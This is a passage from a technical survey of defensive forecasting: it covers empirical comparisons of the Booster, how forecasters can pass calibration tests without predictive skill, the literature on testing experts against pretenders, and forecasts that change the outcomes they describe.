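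Some of these margins may depend on the choice of rivals and settings. On the synthetic stream with the hidden rules, gradient boosting improved steadily as Noarov and Roth increased its step size, but it never matched the Booster. The Booster also kept its lead when they repeated this check on Electricity and Occupancy, but they did not repeat it on the regression streams. None of the rivals predicts by repeating the previous outcome, a method that would probably be hard to beat on Occupancy, where the readings are a minute apart. The comparison also omits K29. On the real streams the weak rules are linear in 128 features, so K29 with the features $(p,x)$ would be a natural alternative and require equally little computation.

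Noarov and Roth also tested a version that runs learners on several time scales at once, so that its guarantees hold on every stretch of consecutive rounds. It takes about six times as long to run as the basic version. It lowered the Brier score on Electricity from 0.0772 to 0.0644 and helped slightly on Airlines and Occupancy, but did slightly worse on Bank. It also improved the score on four of five streams of insect-sensor data with known shifts in conditions. On the fifth, where conditions changed gradually throughout, it did slightly worse than the basic version, scoring 0.1711 against 0.1700.

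## Judging what a passed test shows

Noarov and Roth judged the Booster mainly by comparing its Brier score with those of rival methods. This is more informative than checking whether it met its own guarantees, because some forecasters meet strict guarantees with useless forecasts.

### Passing without predicting

The simplest case is a forecaster who controls only his overall bias, by repeating yesterday's weather. If his first forecast is 0, as Perdomo and Recht suggest, his errors cancel until only the latest outcome is left, so their total never exceeds 1. (Under Perdomo and Recht's printed rule, the forecast is 1 whenever the past errors add up to exactly zero, so it doesn't always repeat yesterday's weather.) Vovk and colleagues give the same bound whether the forecast in that case is 0 or 1.

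If wet and dry days alternate, this forecaster is certain and wrong every day after the first. His Brier score is close to 1, the worst possible, but his average bias over 10,000 days is at most 0.0001.

In Perdomo and Recht's quantile example, Forecaster achieves the desired coverage without using the data. Suppose an engineer wants forecasts of a level that a river will stay at or below on 90% of days. If the forecasts have covered at most 90% of days so far, Forecaster announces the highest possible level, and otherwise he announces the lowest. The river never exceeds the highest level and always exceeds the lowest, so he knows in advance which forecasts will succeed. He announces the highest level on day 1 and the lowest on day 2, then repeats a cycle of nine high forecasts and one low one. After 10,000 days, his coverage is within 0.01 percentage points of 90%. Testing the high and low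 forecasts separately reveals the problem, because his coverage is 100% for the high forecasts and zero for the low ones.

If wet and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 0.5 for rain is calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.25, although anyone who noticed the pattern could score 0. Suppose Forecaster instead uses yesterday's outcome as the object and runs K29 with the Fermi–Sobolev kernel, separately for days after dry weather and days after wet weather. He forecasts 0.5 on the first day of each kind. From the fourth day on, he correctly forecasts 1 after every dry day and 0 after every wet one. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the second scores better because his object tells him yesterday's weather.

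### Checks before trusting the forecasts

The first step in judging a pass is to identify what the test ignores. A quick way to do this is to look for a forecasting rule that passes without using the objects or without using the outcomes. If one exists, a pass gives no reason to think that the forecasts contain any information. A defensive forecaster passes his own test on every sequence, so a pass on that test confirms only that his program works.

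Next, compute whether the guarantee means anything for a record of realistic length. Suppose a test function $f$ gives the rounds an average weight of $w$, and the user can tolerate a bias of $b$. K29* guarantees this only after

$$N\ge\left(\frac{c\,\|f\|}{2wb}\right)^2$$

rounds, where $c^2$ is the kernel's largest value. For the Fermi–Sobolev kernel and a tent of half-width 0.1, with $w=0.2$ and $b=0.05$, this is about 67,000 rounds, or 183 years of daily forecasts. A weak guarantee doesn't make the forecasts bad. Once a record exists, the user can calculate its actual bias, and needs the bound only for rounds still to come.

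The next step is to compare the Brier score with those of simple baselines on the same days. Suppose 30% of days are wet, and 60% of the days after a wet day are wet. Then about 17% of the days after a dry day are wet. Over a long record, the baselines score as follows.

| Baseline | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Repeat yesterday's outcome | 0.240 |
| Always say 0.3 | 0.210 |
| Say 0.6 after a wet day and 0.17 after a dry one | 0.171 |

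A defensive forecaster that scores 0.19 here does better than the first two baselines but worse than a rule that uses two numbers. The last two baselines are both calibrated, so we cannot use a calibration test to choose between them.

Finally, run tests that Forecaster did not prepare for. Any rival who announces probabilities $q$ can supply one. Skeptic stakes

$$K\,\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

when his capital is $K$, which multiplies it by $q/p$ if it rains and by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ if it doesn't. If the weather alternates and Forecaster always says 0.5, a rival who gives a probability of 0.9 to a change in the weather multiplies Skeptic's money by 1.8 a day, or by 357 in ten days. Skeptic must choose the rival before seeing the outcomes. Someone who searches an old record for a profitable bet will nearly always find one.

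Forecasts for several days ahead allow another kind of test. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) lets Skeptic buy tickets at today's prices and sell them tomorrow at Forecaster's revised prices. In the climate above, suppose Forecaster always says 0.3 for the day after tomorrow but uses the two-number rule for tomorrow. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated. On a wet Monday, Skeptic buys tickets on rain for Wednesday at 0.30. On Tuesday, the price changes to 0.60 or 0.17. It averages 0.43, so his average gain is about 0.13 per ticket before Wednesday's weather is known.

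Vovk shows that a single change of forecast can never prove Forecaster inconsistent, because Forecaster may have learned something that the record doesn't include. A weather service, for example, receives data from stations around the world between one morning and the next. Skeptic has evidence against the forecasts only if he repeatedly profits from the revisions.

### Predictions or descriptions of the past?

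In Vovk and Shafer's theorem, the forecaster works from past discrepancies and succeeds whatever happens next. They therefore find it awkward to call his probabilities predictions and suggest "descriptions of the past" instead.

Their theorem also affects what it means to call a sequence random. Andrei Kolmogorov distinguished phenomena that are merely unpredictable from those that have definite probabilities, and wondered why probability theory applies to the real world at all. Vovk and Shafer answer that if Forecaster can fit probabilities to any sequence, the success of those probabilities needs no further explanation. For the same reason, someone who says that a sequence follows a completely unknown probability law has said very little. Specifying the law in advance makes the claim much stronger, because the outcomes can then refute it.

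A specified law also constrains a forecaster who wants to avoid refutation. Suppose the law gives rain a probability of 0.7 every day and Forecaster gives it 0.5. Two gamblers bet in the way described above, one against Forecaster and the other against the law, both using a compromise probability of about 0.604. If it rains, the first gambler's capital is multiplied by 1.209 and the second's by 0.863. If it stays dry, the factors are 0.791 and 1.319. The product of the two capitals grows by about 4.4% a day whether or not it rains, so after a year at least one gambler has multiplied his money by at least about 2,400. So if the law is not failing, Forecaster can keep the first gambler from winning only by moving his forecasts towards 0.7.

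Shafer thinks the important issue is whether people can agree on a sequence of similar cases to which today's question belongs. If they can, defensive forecasting can give good probabilities relative to whatever the forecaster knows, without needing a true model. Whether it will rain tomorrow belongs to such a sequence, but whether a particular colleague paid his coffee dues may not. In that case, someone has to weigh the evidence in another way.

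Perdomo and Recht argue that a user who computes a past frequency and expects it to continue is making an assumption, and that nothing in the past data can show whether it is right. They judge a forecast relative to a stated measure of error and a stated competitor. Once the user has chosen both, defensive forecasting is a matter of bookkeeping, but no algorithm can determine whether those choices capture what the user needs.

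The two views are compatible, as the alternating weather shows. The forecaster who uses yesterday's outcome as his object would keep his guarantee even if the pattern broke down on day 1,000. His score is perfect until then because the weather happened to keep alternating. Vovk and Shafer are right that the guarantee itself contains no prediction. But the same forecasts can predict well if the regularities in the record continue, and a good score on new days is evidence that they have continued so far.

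### Telling an expert from a pretender

An inspector may want to know both how good a forecaster's record looks and whether the forecaster understands the process. Pomatto (2021) describes a true expert as someone who knows the actual distribution of the data and is willing to report it. A pretender, by contrast, knows only how the inspector will test him. In *Calibration and Expert Testing*, Olszewski (2015) calls the study of this problem "strategic hypothesis testing".

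*Calibeating* remarks that Foster and Vohra's theorem already casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that a more sophisticated test of the same general kind doesn't help, because a pretender who randomises can pass any such test that doesn't reject the true probabilities. Shmaya proved a corresponding result for every Borel test of an infinite record, a class that includes any test an inspector is likely to write down.

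The pretender succeeds because the inspector has promised to pass an expert whatever the true distribution is. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised forecasting strategy passes the test against every distribution. An inspector who wants to detect pretenders has to change the conditions of the test.

One change is to require the forecaster to state the whole theory on the first day, including the probability of rain after every possible run of weather. Dekel and Feinberg (2006), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, assign each theory a set of infinite sequences on which it passes. The theory gives this set probability 1, so a true expert passes. But the set is small in a topological sense called category I. It consists of countably many pieces, and for each piece, any finite run of weather can continue in a way that rules out that piece.

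For example, a fair coin gives probability 1 to the sequences in which the proportion of heads tends to one half, yet these sequences form a category I set. If a pretender picks at random from a countable list of theories, the sequences on which at least one of them passes still form a category I set. René Baire proved that such a set cannot contain every sequence. Pretenders who choose from a continuous range of theories are harder to rule out. Dekel and Feinberg proved that some test of this kind makes every pretender fail on uncountably many sequences, however he randomises, but their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, which can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of set theory.

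*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that is unlikely to reject the true distribution and that no forecaster ignorant of that distribution can be confident of passing on every sequence. K29 without objects could take such a test, because its rule fixes a forecast after every possible history and so defines a complete theory. It would pass a category test on only a small set of sequences, even though it passes its own calibration test on every sequence.

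These results help less when the inspector has a deadline. If he must decide within 1,000 days, only finitely many sequences of outcomes are possible, and the minimax argument applies again. The pretender can pick a complete theory at random so that, whatever the sequence, its probability of not being rejected by the deadline is almost as high as the inspector guarantees to an expert. The inspector can expose the pretender eventually, but cannot say in advance by what date.

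The inspector can instead give up the promise to pass every possible expert. Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, present a day-by-day calibration test that a pretender cannot manipulate, but it fails true experts for a category I set of distributions. Such a set is again small in the topological sense, and the fair coin shows that a topologically small set can contain exactly the cases that matter. Feinberg and Lambert credit Colin Stewart with an earlier test of this kind, based on likelihoods.

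*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) restricts the theories to ones whose parameters a forecaster can learn from data, as in standard statistical models. The expert names a date by which he will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. For example, he might promise to state on 1 March, to within two percentage points, the share of wet days over the rest of the year. A true expert passes this test, which a pretender cannot manipulate. This is the easiest of these ideas to use in practice because it requires only a date and a number.

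The impossibility results also concern a forecaster tested alone. If one expert gives rain a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2 on the same days, at most one of them can be right about how often it rains on those days. An inspector can use such disagreements to expose a pretender if one of the other forecasters is a true expert. When no expert is available, comparison with a baseline forecast partly serves the same purpose.

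Someone who only wants to make decisions may not need to identify the expert. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that the literature on testing includes no account of how anyone benefits from knowing whether a forecaster is informed. The farmer with the hay, for example, has the same regret bound whether his forecasts come from a meteorologist who passes the required tests or from K29. He would gain from finding a true expert only if that expert's forecasts led to lower losses, which he can check directly.

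### When the forecast changes the outcome

A school's forecasts, unlike the farmer's weather forecasts, can change the outcomes they describe. For example, counsellors might give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some threshold. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that some forecasts remain correct even after people react, but they gave no efficient way to find such forecasts.

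*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* finds them with K29. The objects, such as students' past grades, come from a fixed distribution that the forecasts don't affect. Each forecast may affect its own outcome in any way, including a jump at a threshold. Forecaster runs K29 for $n$ rounds, publishing each forecast and observing the result. In each round, K29 uses the record so far to produce a rule that turns any object into a forecast. Forecaster keeps all $n$ rules and picks one at random for each new student.

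For $M$ continuous test functions with values between $-1$ and 1, the average weighted error of this random rule is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac Mn}+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The first term is K29's bound, which holds because K29 does not require outcomes to be unaffected by the forecasts. The second accounts for chance variation in the students and outcomes he observed. With 100 tests and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.21 after 10,000 rounds and 0.021 after a million.

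The forecasts can also be stable, meaning no rival in a chosen class would have had a noticeably lower Brier score on the same outcomes. If the tests compare the forecasting errors with the forecast and with each rival's forecast, and every test's error is at most $\varepsilon$, any rival's advantage is at most $4\varepsilon$. (The paper gives $2\varepsilon$ because it halves the squared error.) But the outcomes might have been different if Forecaster had published the rival's forecasts instead.

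An example from the same paper shows how much this can matter. The event happens with probability $p+0.01$ if the published forecast $p$ is at most 0.5, and with probability $p-0.01$ if it is higher. A forecaster who says 0.5 half the time and slightly more the other half is nearly unbiased under every continuous test, because the errors of $+0.01$ and $-0.01$ cancel. His Brier score is 0.25. If he always said 0, the event would happen 1% of the time and his score would be 0.01. Always saying 1 would also score 0.01. The paper states that the calibrated forecaster has the worst possible score, but always saying 0.49 is slightly worse, at 0.2501.

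To stay calibrated, a defensive forecaster has to move away from the better forecasts. Always forecasting 0 leaves a bias of one percentage point. After about 3,300 rounds, this would add up to 33 unforecast events, the most total error that K29* allows with the Fermi–Sobolev kernel. He then has to forecast something else, and his bias can vanish only around 0.5, where the event is hardest to predict.

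Even the most accurate forecast may lead to a bad result. In the earlier example, the council salts the road when the published probability of ice reaches 50%. Calibrated forecasts stay near 0.5, and the road is icy on about half of all days. No constant forecast gets a Brier score below 0.25. If Forecaster said 100% every day, his score would be 1, the worst possible, but there would never be any ice. Someone who cares about accidents should therefore count icy days instead of squared errors, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* provides a framework that allows this choice of loss. But Forecaster would first have to learn how the council responds to different forecasts, and a record of forecasts near 0.5 contains little information about that. The council might also change its threshold once it noticed that the forecast was always 100%.
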